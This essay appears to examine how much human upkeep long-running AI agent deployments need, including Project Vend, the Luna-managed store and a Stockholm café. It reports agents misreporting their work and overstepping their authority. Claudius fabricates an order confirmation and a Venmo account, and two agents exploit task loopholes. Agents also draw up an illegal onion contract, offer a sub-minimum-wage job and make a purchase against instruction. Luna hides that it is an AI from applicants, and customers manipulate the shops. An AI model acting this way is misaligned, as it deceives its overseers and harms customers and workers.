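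However, the minutes people spend on interventions are a poor measure of their influence. The deadline extension in CRUX #2 gave the agents 20% more time, but granting it may have taken only as long as typing the message. Counting minutes also leaves out time spent on standby. An engineer who is on call all weekend but never gets a call adds nothing to the total, even if the operator would not have risked running the agent without someone on call.

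The longest unattended run seems closest to what people mean when they say that an agent worked alone. Even without timestamps, it is possible to calculate a minimum. If people intervene $n$ times in a run of length $T$, they divide it into at most $n+1$ stretches, and the longest stretch $L$ can't be shorter than the average:

$$L \geq \frac{T}{n+1}$$

For CRUX #1, that gives at least 240/6 = 40 hours. The actual figure could be much higher, and the released logs should help establish it.

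An agent can score better on this measure when its operators neglect it. One that crashes on Friday evening and stays down until Monday morning has gone more than 60 hours without intervention and done no work. The clock should therefore stop when the agent stops working. Even then, the longest run is the deployment's best stretch, and a longer deployment has more chances to produce a long one by luck. Operators should publish the median stretch as well, or preferably the length of every stretch, which would also help with estimating how long the agent could run without intervention.

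None of these units reflects what people changed. A reminder in the chat may affect the next few steps, whereas a line added to the standing instructions goes into every later prompt, which on CRUX #1's schedule would be at least 288 times a day. Such an edit could easily have more effect than a hundred reminders, yet it counts as one intervention and may take two minutes. Replacing the model could matter even more. It makes sense to list redesigns like these one by one, with the text before and after, and keep them out of any average.

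### How often people interrupt working agents

The best usage data come from coding assistants, whose users are often nearby and can step in. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) examined the use of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and of Anthropic's models in other companies' software. It measured Claude Code's work in turns. A turn starts when the agent begins working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

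The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat. Even turns that long are far shorter than a ten-day run, but a turn can end simply because the agent has finished.

New users interrupted about 5% of turns, while more experienced users interrupted about 9%. Experienced users also let the agent act without asking for approval in over 40% of sessions, compared with roughly 20% for newer users. Anthropic's interpretation is that beginners approve each step and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. If that is right, an operator could intervene more as the agent gains autonomy, simply because the operator has stopped approving everything in advance. Anthropic also suggests that experienced users might attempt harder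 tasks, which the data don't rule out.

Between August and December 2025, the average number of interventions per session by the company's own staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Together, these changes are better evidence of growing independence than the fall in interventions alone, since people can also intervene less because they have stopped checking.

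The reasons for stopping are useful for classifying upkeep:

- **Interruptions by people:** 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections, which is re-prompting. Another 17% came when the agent was slow, hanging or doing too much, which is closer to repair or rescue. In 7% of cases the user had simply received enough help to continue alone.
- **Stops by the agent:** 35% offered the user a choice between approaches, 12% requested missing credentials or access, and 11% sought approval or confirmation.

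On complex tasks, the agent stopped to ask questions more often than people interrupted it. A log of only interruptions would therefore miss much of the help people give, because they also help by answering the agent's questions.

Anthropic studied its own product and used Claude to classify the sessions, most of which involved software engineering. The data also predate the current models. They are good evidence that interruption rates depend on the user and the product as well as the model, but a poor basis for predicting how often a shop's AI manager will need help in late 2026.

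### Lessons from self-driving cars

Developers of self-driving cars have already argued about counting interventions. California's Department of Motor Vehicles required companies testing such cars on public roads to report disengagements each year, meaning occasions when the technology failed or when safety required the test driver to take over. Many people used the reports to rank companies by miles driven per disengagement.

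The rankings were a poor guide to which car drove best, because companies had some discretion in judging whether safety had required a takeover, and they chose where to test. A thousand miles on quiet suburban roads should produce fewer takeovers than a thousand miles in central San Francisco. Similarly, ten days of waiting for Apple produced fewer interventions per hour than ten days of harder work might have. A company could also improve its figures by encouraging drivers to wait longer before taking over, which would make testing more dangerous.

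Disengagement counts also left out much of the help from remote staff. Someone in an office can send a stuck car guidance on getting round an obstacle while the car keeps driving itself. This resembles re-prompting and generally would not count as a disengagement. In 2023, the robotaxi company Cruise said its driverless cars started a remote-assistance session about every four to five miles. Its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, said the cars received such assistance 2–4% of the time. The cars sound much more dependent on people by the first figure than by the second, though both describe the same service. Cruise also said its cars often requested help before they were sure they needed it, so neither figure shows how many sessions were necessary.

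### When the aim is to find the upper limit

There is a good reason not to count every intervention against an agent. Researchers sometimes want to know the most an agent can do under favourable conditions. If a CAPTCHA (a test meant to keep out software) stops the agent in the first hour, they don't learn whether it could have done the next week's work. Kapoor and colleagues argue that people should remove such obstacles, because what agents can do only with help today may soon be common, and institutions need time to prepare.

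The deadline extension in CRUX #2 seems a fair use of the method. Kirgis and colleagues wanted to give the agents every chance, which makes the papers' failure more informative. If humans had refused to handle Apple's security dialogs in CRUX #1, the experiment would have measured little besides Apple's defences.

But a test of the upper limit supports a claim about what an agent can do with particular help. Kapoor and colleagues accept that headline results from such tests can overstate autonomy without careful documentation. It also isn't always obvious which obstacles are incidental. A spammer would willingly log in on an agent's behalf and could spread eight hours of setup over thousands of apps, so CRUX #1's interventions do little to weaken its warning about spam. But the login might be the hardest part for an escaped agent with no human accomplice.

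Where the budget allows, the best way to measure how much human guidance contributes is to run the task with and without it. Kapoor and colleagues describe an experiment by Dimitris Papailiopoulos and collaborators, who asked two coding agents to train a neural network to work as a general-purpose computer. Without guidance, both agents failed and submitted solutions that exploited loopholes in the task. With guidance, one of them, Claude Code, succeeded.

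### What an operator should publish

Kapoor and colleagues recommend documenting precisely when, why and how humans step in. They also advise researchers to state what they are measuring, rehearse first, monitor the agent in real time, report costs, and analyse and release the logs. Almost every published evaluation they surveyed lacked at least one of four basics: a clear object of measurement, documented interventions, public logs, or an account of cost alongside capability.

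For a deployment that lasts months, "when, why and how" needs some expansion. A useful record would include:

- **Setup:** the hours spent, the number of rehearsals, and the accounts, money and legal commitments that people arranged.
- **Running time:** when each agent was working, idle or down, with sub-agents listed separately.
- **Each intervention:** when the trouble began, when someone noticed and when they acted; who asked for help; and the exact message or change.
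- **Versions:** dated copies of the standing instructions, and the dates of changes to the model, tools and memory.
- **Automatic help:** the number and wording of wake-up messages, and the number of automatic restarts.
- **Checks and refusals:** how often staff looked without acting, and how often they refused or edited something that the agent proposed.
- **Missed interventions:** cases where someone should have stepped in, such as the invented phone number.

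The time between the start of the trouble and the response deserves particular attention, because it helps to show whether the intervention was necessary.

*Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) comes close to this standard in describing who does what. A person approves the instructions for each run, enters the key used to pay for the model and hands over the terminal. The person would also decide any permission requests, but there were none in the evaluation runs. A second agent then manages the research agent. It resumes the session with a fixed message when the research agent hits a usage limit, and later passes on a reviewer's comments word for word. During development, the manager's assessments of earlier runs led to changes in the instructions, but these stayed the same throughout the evaluation.

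Under that arrangement, a count of human interventions could be zero even though the research agent needs regular restarts. The paper avoids misleading readers by describing the manager's work and stating that its messages contain no research advice. Operators who use one agent to maintain another should report the same details, because a free-form message from a managing agent can steer the work as much as one from a person.

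The record should be stored where the agents can't change it, and someone other than the agents should write the entries about human help. Operators can't always publish full transcripts. Kirgis and colleagues withheld the detailed logs of one run because the research paper behind it was still unpublished, and a shop has to protect its customers' messages. An intervention log is easier to release because it mostly concerns the operator's staff, whose names the operator can replace with job titles.

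## Project Vend: the shop in Anthropic's office

Anthropic's two reports on Project Vend contain no intervention log, so the upkeep can't be counted as precisely as for CRUX #1. The reports describe many of the jobs people did, and the founders of Andon Labs have described more in interviews. These accounts show fairly well who did what, but seldom how often they did it.

### Who ran the shop in the first month

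The original shop was a small fridge with some baskets on top and an iPad for checkout. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7. Under its instructions, it owned a vending machine, should make a profit, and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. For about a month in spring 2025, according to Anthropic, Claudius decided what to stock, what to charge, when to reorder and how to reply to customers. The customers were Anthropic employees, who messaged it on Slack.

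Andon Labs did most of the remaining work. Its founders, Lukas Petersson and Axel Backlund, describe the early work in Latent Space's *Reality*, a podcast interview from June 2026. They finished the first version in about three days by reusing the code of Vending-Bench, their simulated vending business, and replacing the simulated parts. Backlund says this made the agent annoyingly hard to restart. So staff probably restarted it at times, but Anthropic's report on the first phase mentions no restarts.

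Under the instructions, Andon Labs would charge Claudius an hourly fee for restocking or inspecting the machine, while questions were free. The shop's accounts could have been an unusually good record of upkeep, because every hour of labour would have appeared in them, but Anthropic published neither the fee nor the hours.

People also oversaw the agent's money. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Autonomous Organizations*, an interview from mid-2025, Backlund explains that customers' payments went into a balance in Andon Labs' own database, which the agent saw as its bank account. Claudius chose what to buy, but staff were always "in the loop" for big purchases and could block them. Backlund describes the staff as very lenient, but says they would not have bought, for example, a 10-inch titanium cube for $6,000.

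Customers also gave business advice. One suggested taking pre-orders for unusual items, and Claudius announced a "Custom Concierge" service. Another questioned the 25% discount for Anthropic employees, who made up nearly all the customers. Claudius announced a plan to eliminate discount codes but went back to offering them within days.

These messages are hard to classify because advice from an operator's employee normally counts as the operator's intervention, and almost every customer worked for Anthropic. It seems more sensible to apply that rule only to the people running the project and to list everyone else as customers, though these customers were unusually ready both to correct the agent and to trick it.

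The shop lost money. Claudius did not accept an offer of $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online. It also sold tungsten cubes, which had become fashionable in the office, for less than it had paid. *What Is Claude?*, a 2026 New Yorker article by Lewis-Kraus, reports that cube sales on a single day in April cut Claudius's net worth by 17%. For a time, Claudius told customers to send payments to a Venmo account it had made up. Somebody presumably noticed and corrected this, but Anthropic doesn't say who, so the record probably omits at least one intervention.

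### Whether the agent dealt with suppliers

Claudius had an email tool for contacting wholesalers and asking for physical help, but the tool could not send real email. Andon Labs played the wholesaler without telling the agent. Lewis-Kraus instead writes that messages to wholesalers went to Andon Labs first, so staff may have passed some of them on.

That proved useful at least once. Petersson told The Cognitive Revolution that the agent wrote an email to someone at MIT asking to stock its vending machine with state-of-the-art language-processing algorithms, on a budget of $1 million. Staff stopped the email. He doesn't date the incident, so it may have happened after the first month. It counts as a rescue, needed only because of the agent's mistake.

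Claudius did part of a buyer's job. It picked the products, wrote the orders, and made good use of a real web search tool. When someone asked for Chocomel, a brand of chocolate milk, it quickly found two sellers of Dutch products. But the goods on the shelves were real, and the agent could neither write to a shop nor pay one, so people must have done the buying. This physical and legal work recurred with every delivery and may have been one of the largest items of upkeep in the first phase.

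There is good evidence that Claudius could find suppliers, but very little that it could deal with them. A real wholesaler may refuse a small order, send the wrong goods or stop replying. Staff who want an experiment to continue have little reason to do any of this, so the first phase barely tested Claudius's ability to build relationships with suppliers and negotiate prices down. Backlund says that running a vending machine really well involves both, though a simple algorithm could run one fairly well.

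The agent's account of its orders was also unreliable. Backlund recalls confronting it about an order it claimed to have placed but had not. When asked for the confirmation, the agent wrote a fake one, emailed it to itself and forwarded it to staff.

### The identity confusion as a test of recovery

If an agent goes badly wrong and then recovers without a repair, that is some evidence that it can maintain itself. The best-documented candidate for such a recovery in Project Vend began on the afternoon of 31 March 2025, when Claudius described a conversation about restocking with Sarah at Andon Labs, where nobody of that name worked.

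When a real employee pointed this out, Claudius threatened to look for other restocking services. It also complained about the tone of an Andon Labs employee. Backlund thinks it complained because he usually answered its formal business messages very briefly. Claudius claimed to have telephoned Andon Labs' main office. Lewis-Kraus quotes Backlund's reply that it had hallucinated the call and that there was no main office. Claudius then claimed to have visited in person, at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the family's address in the television series The Simpsons.

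The next morning, Claudius told customers that it would deliver their products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Employees answered that a language model can't wear clothes or carry anything. Claudius responded by trying to send many emails to Anthropic's security team. The emails probably never arrived because of the limits of its email tool.

Several people had by now told the agent the truth, without effect. Petersson says the behaviour lasted more than 36 hours and kept getting worse. It ended with another invented event, the meeting with security. According to the agent's notes, security staff told it that somebody had modified it to believe it was a real person, as an April Fool's joke. Claudius repeated this explanation to confused employees and went back to running the shop.

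Anthropic writes that Claudius "eventually realized" it was April Fool's Day. Petersson recalls that an uncomfortable employee first asked whether this was an April Fool's joke, and that Claudius then took up the idea. He was speaking from memory, but his version is more detailed and doesn't contradict Anthropic's. If he is right, Claudius recovered partly because a customer accidentally suggested a way out.

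Anthropic says it is "not entirely clear" why the episode occurred or how Claudius recovered. Petersson speculates that the notes of the imaginary meeting happened to be the right text to cancel the effect of everything before them in the model's context. Months later, Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team behind the project, was asked why the agent had described itself as wearing a blazer and tie. He answered "we just genuinely don't know", as quoted in CBS News' *Why Anthropic's AI Claude tried to contact the FBI in a test*.

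The founders say that the agent reset itself, which suggests that a repair was unnecessary. But the confusion took up about 5% of a month-long run, and the agent returned to work believing a false explanation. Because nobody knows why it recovered, it is unclear whether it would do so again.

The experiment's setup may be partly to blame. Anthropic acknowledges that Claudius had discovered aspects of it that were "somewhat deceptive". For example, Claudius was communicating through Slack but had been told it was using email.

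### What changed in phase two

Anthropic published its report on the second phase in December 2025. By then the shop had a second machine in San Francisco and branches in New York and London, and weekly losses were rare. The phases have no clear boundary because Anthropic and Andon Labs kept changing the system throughout. The table lists the main changes and how each could have increased profits.

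| Change | How it could have helped |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.0, then 4.5, in place of 3.7 | Better decisions |
| A customer-records system | Fewer lost orders and forgotten customers |
| The cost of each item always on display | Fewer sales below cost |
| A web browser for checking prices and delivery | More realistic quotes |
| Payment links | Customers could pay before the agent ordered |
| Enforced procedures for new product requests | Higher prices, because the agent checked before quoting |
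| Stronger prompts | Fewer unwise discounts |
| Seymour Cash, an AI "CEO" | Closer control of discounts, in theory |
| Clothius, an agent for custom merchandise | Profitable new products, and less for Claudius to do |
| A laser etching machine bought by Andon Labs | Cheaper engraving of tungsten cubes |

These are all forms of redesign except the last, which is reprovisioning. Anthropic counts the enforced procedures among the most effective. In the first phase, Claudius answered requests with low prices and optimistic delivery times. People noticed these errors and wrote rules into its prompt for the second phase that made it check both with its research tools first, so prices went up and waits got longer. Anthropic compares this to bureaucracy, which stores what an institution has learned from its errors.

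The CEO, Seymour Cash, was less successful. It set sales targets for Claudius and ruled on Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently. After it was introduced, the number of discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items by half. But refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and both give up all the revenue from a sale, while a discount gives up only part. Seymour Cash refused more than 100 of Claudius's requests but approved about eight times as many.

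It was also careless with figures. In one message to Claudius, it put the gap to a $15,000 revenue target at $12,287.25, about $64 less than the message's own numbers imply. Anthropic suggests that the business may have started to make money in spite of the CEO, and notes that both agents ran on the same underlying model and so shared many blind spots. Petersson similarly thinks that both were helpful assistants deep down, and that hours of talking to each other brought this out despite the CEO's ruthless prompt.

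### Why the profits don't measure the model

Anthropic says that changes to the setup seem to have stabilised and then improved the business. It changed the models, tools, instructions and staff of AI agents over the same months, and had no comparison shop where only the model changed. A fairer test would give Sonnet 3.7 the new tools and Sonnet 4.5 the old ones, and let both serve similar customers.

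Anthropic also reports that its employees had begun to tire of pressing Claudius for deals, which would have raised profits even if the agent had stayed just as gullible. The published profits combine all the locations, so some of the growth may come from having more fridges.

Anthropic also doesn't say whether the profits are net of the cost of running the models or of the hours that people spent buying, delivering and stacking goods. If those costs are left out, the operators could have lost money in a week when the shop showed a profit.

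Better models probably helped. Backlund told Latent Space in 2026 that Claudius, running on a newer Sonnet model, had become better at avoiding prices that were too low and needed less supervision from Seymour Cash. But this is one developer's impression, and by then people had also spent a year improving the agents' tools and prompts.

### The upkeep in phase two

Anthropic writes in its report that the agents "still needed a great deal of human support". Some of this was physical work, such as delivering items and stacking shelves, and some was "extricating them from the sticky situations with customers".

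Anthropic gave Claudius no payment interface, so that it would always check with a human before buying. CBS News describes human oversight as limited, but reports that people reviewed the agent's purchase requests, stepped in when it got stuck and did the physical labour, which together make up much of a shop's daily work.

The approvals were necessary, but mainly because of the operators' rule rather than a limit on the agent's ability. In mid-2025, Backlund and Petersson already thought that a model could click through an online checkout, though slowly and with some help with two-factor authentication. By June 2026, the agents were buying from Amazon themselves. In one incident, Seymour Cash told Claudius not to buy an item because Seymour Cash would handle the order, but Claudius had already started the checkout, didn't read the message in time and bought it anyway. Removing the rule spared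 people a regular task but also took away their chance to catch a mistake before the money was spent.

The onion contract is a better example of an agent needing help because of its own failing. An engineer asked Claudius to agree in advance on a price for a large quantity of onions in January. Seymour Cash proposed 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound, $260 in total, with the two sides settling any difference from the market price in cash. Both agents were ready to go ahead. Then another employee told them about the Onion Futures Act, a 1958 US law that bans such contracts, and Seymour Cash cancelled the plan.

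Both agents had web search and could have looked up the law, but neither did. Petersson has noticed the same pattern when people try to trick the agents. A model will correctly identify something as illegal when asked directly, but miss this when somebody leads it into doing it. If this is right, giving the agents more information would not have removed the need for a person here.

After an employee reported shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire that person as a security officer at $10 an hour. A colleague had to explain that Claudius had no authority to employ anyone and that the offer was well below California's minimum wage.

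The election of the "imposter CEO" was more serious. Claudius was holding a vote on a name for the new CEO agent. One participant claimed the support of all 164,000 Apple employees, and Claudius added 164,000 votes. Later, it confused choosing a name with choosing a CEO, and announced that an employee called Mihir had won the job. According to Anthropic, the project's overseers "had to wrest control back" and give it to Seymour Cash. Petersson says that the human CEO resigned the next day. Both accounts may be true, but they suggest different amounts of intervention. Anthropic's is probably more reliable, because it was published much sooner after the event and because Petersson misremembers which model ran the first shop in the same interview.

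The agents sometimes needed supervision at night and had none. Staff woke to find that Claudius and Seymour Cash had been exchanging messages for hours about "eternal transcendence", with long strings of emojis. Backlund complained that this used up tokens, which cost money. In one message, an agent celebrated a stretch of 12 hours and 47 minutes. Such a night would score well on a measure of time without human intervention. People eventually curbed the habit with what Anthropic calls "more aggressive prompting", which is a form of redesign.

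Backlund and Petersson told The Cognitive Revolution they had begun experimenting with a trusted model that edits an agent's responses before anyone sees them, and that they sometimes blocked responses altogether. They didn't say in which shops. Anthropic says it added no sophisticated new defences against manipulation in phase two, so this filtering may not have applied to Claudius. If it did, some of Claudius's better-judged messages were not entirely its own work.

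Backlund says that staff skim the logs, occasionally have models read them, and are "probably missing some things". In the acknowledgements of its report, Anthropic also thanks people for help that the body doesn't mention. Two employees kept the shelves stocked in their respective offices, and two more gave "some sales advice". Anthropic doesn't say whether that advice went to the agents or to the people improving them.

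All this support went to a business chosen for its simplicity. Petersson told Fortune in 2026 that AI performs better in simpler operations, and that vending machines suit it better than the café and the shop Andon Labs opened later.

### The Wall Street Journal trial

By late 2025, Anthropic's employees had mostly lost interest in tricking Claudius, so the company lent a machine to the Wall Street Journal, where reporters tried the setups from both phases. Anthropic wanted to see the agent in an adversarial environment outside the company's control. The trial is therefore a useful check on how much the shop's improvement depended on familiar customers.

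At the Journal, the agent repeatedly set prices to zero and approved inappropriate purchases, according to the AI Incident Database's *Andon Labs* page, which summarises the newspaper's reporting. WBUR's *Letting an AI bot run a vending machine* (2025), which introduces an interview with the columnist Joanna Stern, concludes that only people who want to lose a lot of money should rush to hire such an agent. OECD's *AI-Run Vending Machines Suffer Financial Losses and Manipulation in Real-World Trials* (2025) reports losses of more than $1,000. That summary is AI-generated and covers offices as well as newsrooms, so the whole sum should not be attributed to the Journal.

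The same OECD entry describes the agents as managing the machines "autonomously" and doesn't mention anyone who restocked the machines or approved the agents' purchases. Anthropic's report also leaves out who filled the newsroom's machine, who paid its suppliers and whether Andon Labs stepped in during the trial. The trial is good evidence that the phase two improvements did not withstand determined customers, but without these details it can't show how much less upkeep the agent received away from Anthropic's office.

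In a later test, before a 2026 conference, about 25 Fortune editors and reporters tried to break Vendo, another purchasing agent from Andon Labs, and it refused to buy firearms, edible insects or marijuana. This is weak evidence about whether the agents have become harder to manipulate, because the first version of Claudius also refused openly dangerous requests but lost its money by giving discounts to people who asked politely.

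### The upkeep by kind

The only approvals Anthropic counted in either phase were those Seymour Cash gave to Claudius, and no person took part in them. The table covers both phases in Anthropic's offices.

| Kind | What people did | Not quantified in Anthropic's reports |
|---|---|---|
| Setup | Built the first version in about three days; wrote the instructions; installed the fridge and checkout | Total hours of work before launch |
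| Repair | Probably restarted the agent, which was hard to do | Number of restarts; time out of action |
| Reprovisioning | Added machines in three cities; bought a laser etcher | Cost of equipment and of running the models |
| Re-prompting | Told the agent that Sarah, the phone call and its clothes were not real; gave business advice | Number of corrections, and how many worked |
| Redesign | Replaced the model at least twice; added tools, procedures and two more agents; rewrote prompts | Number of prompt changes; hours of engineering |
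| Approval | Reviewed purchases before paying for them | Number of requests, refusals and edits; waiting time |
| Rescue | Stopped the MIT email, the onion contract and the hiring of a guard; removed the imposter CEO | Total number of rescues; cost of the mistakes nobody caught |
| Physical and legal work | Bought and delivered goods, stocked shelves, played the wholesaler in phase one | Hours of labour; the hourly fee charged to the agent |

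## Andon Market: a store with an AI manager

After selling from office fridges, Andon Labs opened a street-front shop in April 2026. The three-year lease in San Francisco's Cow Hollow district costs $7,500 a month, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026). Luna, the store's Claude-based manager, received $100,000, a corporate card and internet access. Unlike Claudius in Anthropic's office, Luna sells to passers-by and manages paid staff, so many more people can notice its mistakes or quietly make up for them.

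### What Luna decided and what people did

| Area | Luna | People |
|---|---|---|
| Premises | Designed the brand, commissioned a muralist, ordered internet service, rubbish collection and a security system | Signed the lease, and probably helped with permits |
| Goods | Chose the stock, haggled with suppliers, set prices | Restocked the shelves |
| Staff | Advertised jobs, interviewed and chose applicants, set hours | Formally employed the staff and guaranteed their pay |
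| Sales | Took orders by telephone and totalled them on an iPad | Greeted customers and helped them check out |
| Tools | Reported faults and requested new features | Repaired and built the tools |

There is some good evidence that Luna showed initiative. Leah Stamm, an Andon Labs employee, was Luna's main human contact while it set up the store. Slashdot's *AI That Bankrupted a Vending Machine is Now Running a Store*, citing NBC News, quotes her as saying that Luna "went and signed herself up" for rubbish collection and the security system. The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* reports that Luna advertised on the jobs site Indeed, offered some applicants work after one call of five to 15 minutes, and rejected computer science students for lacking retail experience. It didn't always tell applicants that it was an AI, because it thought this would deter good ones. That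 policy is questionable, but Luna seems to have chosen it itself.

The reports are vaguer about what people did. An automated summary of the NBC story, also titled *AI That Bankrupted a Vending Machine is Now Running a Store*, mentions that Luna struggled with some legal permits. Somebody presumably resolved the problem, since the store opened, but the summary is a weak source and doesn't name anyone. NBC News (2026) visited on 10 April and photographed Stamm helping a customer check out. It reported that the Andon Labs team tried to intervene as little as possible but that the store still needed significant human help.

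Luna has claimed to have signed the lease, but the founders signed it, as Good Morning America reports. The description of a September 2026 Komando.com podcast episode, *World's first AI store manager*, makes the same error in stating that Luna used the $100,000 "to sign a lease".

Luna sometimes dealt with its own mistakes. It lost the staff rota the day after opening, then emailed every employee to ask whether someone could come in. When it ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom, it put the other 999 out for sale. At other times it relied on its operator, Andon Labs. Moneywise reports that Luna scheduled an Andon Labs staff member for early one Sunday, when that person was not due to work.

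### The Board

Luna calls the Andon Labs staff who help it "the Board". In its post from the store's thirteenth day, it lists broken tools, missing capabilities and "strategic uncertainties" as reasons for consulting them. It also asks them or the shop's employees for physical work. Most of these jobs would fall to an engineer or a caretaker rather than a board of directors. They are also different kinds of upkeep: fixing the checkout tool is repair, adding a new tool is redesign, and answering a strategic question is re-prompting. Such an answer could settle a business decision that Luna then carries out as its own.

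In response to the Hacker News request for logs, Luna wrote that it makes dozens of decisions a day, most of them without human input. At two dozen a day, it would have made more than 300 by the time of the post, which names four of them. The founders told Observer that they were "monitoring every interaction" and analysing the traces, so Andon Labs probably has most of what it needs to publish a real log.

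Luna's account of who owns the store's outcomes also varies with the question. In the post, it wrote that it owned them, and that a failure would not belong to "a team of engineers pulling levers behind a curtain". When Sherwood News asked whether it deserved pay or equity, it answered that Andon Labs had built it and the store's infrastructure, "so they own the outcome". The second answer fits the lease and the payroll better, but the contradiction is mainly a reason not to use either statement as evidence.

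### The dismissal

On 14 August 2026, Andon Labs announced in a blog post that Luna had decided to fire an employee, which it said was the first such decision by an AI boss that it knew of. In the passage quoted by The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026), the company admitted it had needed to remind Luna to act.

Luna wrote a staff handbook six days before hiring, according to TechFeed, a Japanese site summarising an article in The Decoder. Under the handbook, three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days would bring a formal warning, and further lateness would bring dismissal. The handbook was then no longer in Luna's memory. One employee arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts, once opening the store 68 minutes late when working alone. The employee was on time for only six shifts, so the third late arrival came by the ninth shift at the latest. Luna recorded six of the 17 late arrivals and let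 the other 11 pass.

*That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human* (Barmann, 2026) recounts other problems. The employee asked to buy snacks on the company card. Luna approved the purchase, then withdrew its approval, and the employee bought them anyway. Another time, Luna wrote "STOP" when the employee was about to leave the store unattended.

After months of this, Andon Labs stepped in. The table puts together the sequence from several reports.

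| What happened | Who did it | Kind of help |
|---|---|---|
| Asked Luna to search its memory for its own rules and assess whether the worker was still a good fit | Andon Labs | Re-prompting |
| Recommended a formal warning | Luna | None |
| Prompted Luna further | Andon Labs | Re-prompting |
| Recommended parting ways | Luna | None |
| Reviewed the recommendation | Andon Labs | Approval |
| Told the employee | A person | Physical and legal work |

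Scottish Legal News' *And finally… misanthropic* reports that the Andon Labs manager also told Luna during the exchange that the employee had already received warnings. Luna thought the dismissal should happen in a conversation, so a human had to hold it.

Andon Labs wrote that Luna "needed a nudge", in a passage quoted by Pirate Wires (2026), but other accounts suggest more than a nudge. LobsterBlog's *The Leniency Was the Leash* (2026), a commentary based on TIME's reporting, describes a manager asking a leading question and then making clear that dismissal was the desired outcome. The commentary is second-hand and argues a position, but Scottish Legal News also reports that Luna changed its recommendation only after further prompting. The exact messages would show how far the manager steered the result.

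The reports also disagree about the earlier warnings. The Next Web and Ynet's *AI agent put in charge of human workers* say that Luna had given escalating warnings and arranged extra training. LobsterBlog reports that Andon Labs' agents forgave all 27 late arrivals in its study without a warning. Perhaps only some writers counted informal remarks as warnings.

Whichever account is right, the human manager's input was decisive. The handbook requires a formal warning before dismissal. If Luna had never given one, its first recommendation followed its own policy, and the manager talked it into a harsher one. If Luna had given warnings and forgotten them, the manager supplied a fact that it should have known.

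The first prompt was probably necessary because Luna had failed to address the lateness for months, but Luna could find the rules once somebody told it to look. According to TechFeed, Andon Labs explains that current agents follow direct instructions well but are poor at retaining knowledge over long periods and at acting unprompted. A weekly automatic message telling Luna to compare attendance with the handbook might therefore have replaced the manager's first prompt, but the manager would still have been needed to disagree with Luna's answer.

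Petersson told reporters that the company would step in if Luna made an illegal or unethical decision, and that he didn't consider the firing either. That rule didn't require Andon Labs to raise the lateness. Luna had also approved an employee's request to work every day in May, which LobsterBlog describes as a violation of California labour law. LobsterBlog doesn't say whether anyone at the company stopped this.

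The dismissal probably doesn't count as Luna's own decision, because a person seems to have chosen the outcome first. Luna recommended dismissal after its operator had raised the subject and rejected a milder answer. For the replacement, Luna quickly recommended a candidate who had missed the first interview and may have been under-qualified, according to Barmann.

### Which model made the recommendation

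The Next Web and the automated summary of NBC's April story both identify Luna's model as Claude Sonnet 4.6. TechFeed says Luna was using Claude Opus 4.8 at the time of the dismissal. Both could be right if Andon Labs upgraded Luna between April and the summer, as it repeatedly did with the agent in Project Vend. In that case, The Next Web may have taken the older name from launch coverage. But TechFeed is not very reliable on details, since it dates the store's opening to April 2025, a year too early. It is fairly safe to say that Luna used Sonnet 4.6 at launch, but the model it was using at the time of the dismissal remains uncertain.

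If Luna's model was upgraded, the model that overlooked the handbook may not have been the one that wrote it. Luna's "forgetting" might then have been partly a fault in the handover, and Andon Labs would share responsibility for it. A dated list of model changes would show whether the model changed between the two events.

Andon Labs also tested how several models weigh an employee's interests against those of the business. LobsterBlog reports that GLM 5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, sided with the employee 63% of the time, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sided with the business 74% of the time. An operator could therefore change how a shop treats its staff by switching models, without changing the instructions.

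The test doesn't show that GPT-5.6 Sol would have fired the late employee without help. The test scenario presents the conflict and requires a choice, but Luna mainly failed at an earlier step, by not recognizing that there was a choice to make. A model could take a hard line in the test and still lose track of the handbook while running a store.

### Two mugs in two weeks

In June, John Torous and Jill Noorily, who work on digital psychiatry at Beth Israel Deaconess, a Boston hospital, visited the store and tried to buy two mugs. Customers buy things by picking up a telephone and telling Luna what they want, but Luna was offline. The employee on duty could not take cash, a card, PayPal or Venmo because nobody had authorised it.

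The Next Web reports that the visitors then spent roughly two weeks exchanging emails with Luna. The payment links failed, Luna's instructions contradicted one another, some emails went unanswered, and the mugs arrived broken.

The shop's employee couldn't sell a mug because of how Andon Labs or Luna had set up the store, so having staff there did not protect it against an outage. This setup also makes the store a stricter test of Luna than most, since nobody on the shop floor can cover for it by ringing up sales. An Andon Labs employee was in the store helping customers in April, when NBC's reporter struggled to buy a candle that had no label, but the June visitors had only the shop's own employee.

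It is unclear how often this happens. Andon Labs would know how many hours Luna has been offline during opening times, who restarted it and how long that took, and this would be among the most useful information it could publish. The visitors' two weeks of emails also show that an agent can run without repairs and still fail at a simple sale.

### The Stockholm café

Andon Labs runs a similar experiment in Stockholm, a café managed by an agent called Mona. Fortune reports that when the café needed a barista, the lead agent advertised the job, screened CVs, interviewed applicants by phone and made offers.

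The best-documented human help there came from the baristas. In its first week of ordering, Mona bought 120 eggs for a café without a stove. When staff told it that they couldn't cook them, it suggested using the high-speed oven, and they had to point out that the eggs would probably explode. To deal with fresh tomatoes spoiling, it also ordered 22.5 kg of tinned ones for the sandwiches. The staff began displaying such purchases on a "Hall of Shame" shelf, according to Andon Labs' account, excerpted in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026).

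Preparing the sandwiches is physical work that Mona arranged itself. Telling Mona about the oven is re-prompting that an experienced café manager wouldn't have needed. An operator that logs only what its own engineers do will miss corrections like this, which may be frequent in any business where an agent manages people who know the job better than it does.

LobsterBlog reports that Mona and Luna also approved every time-off request in Andon Labs' study, including seven made with less than 48 hours' notice that left the premises closed.

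### The money

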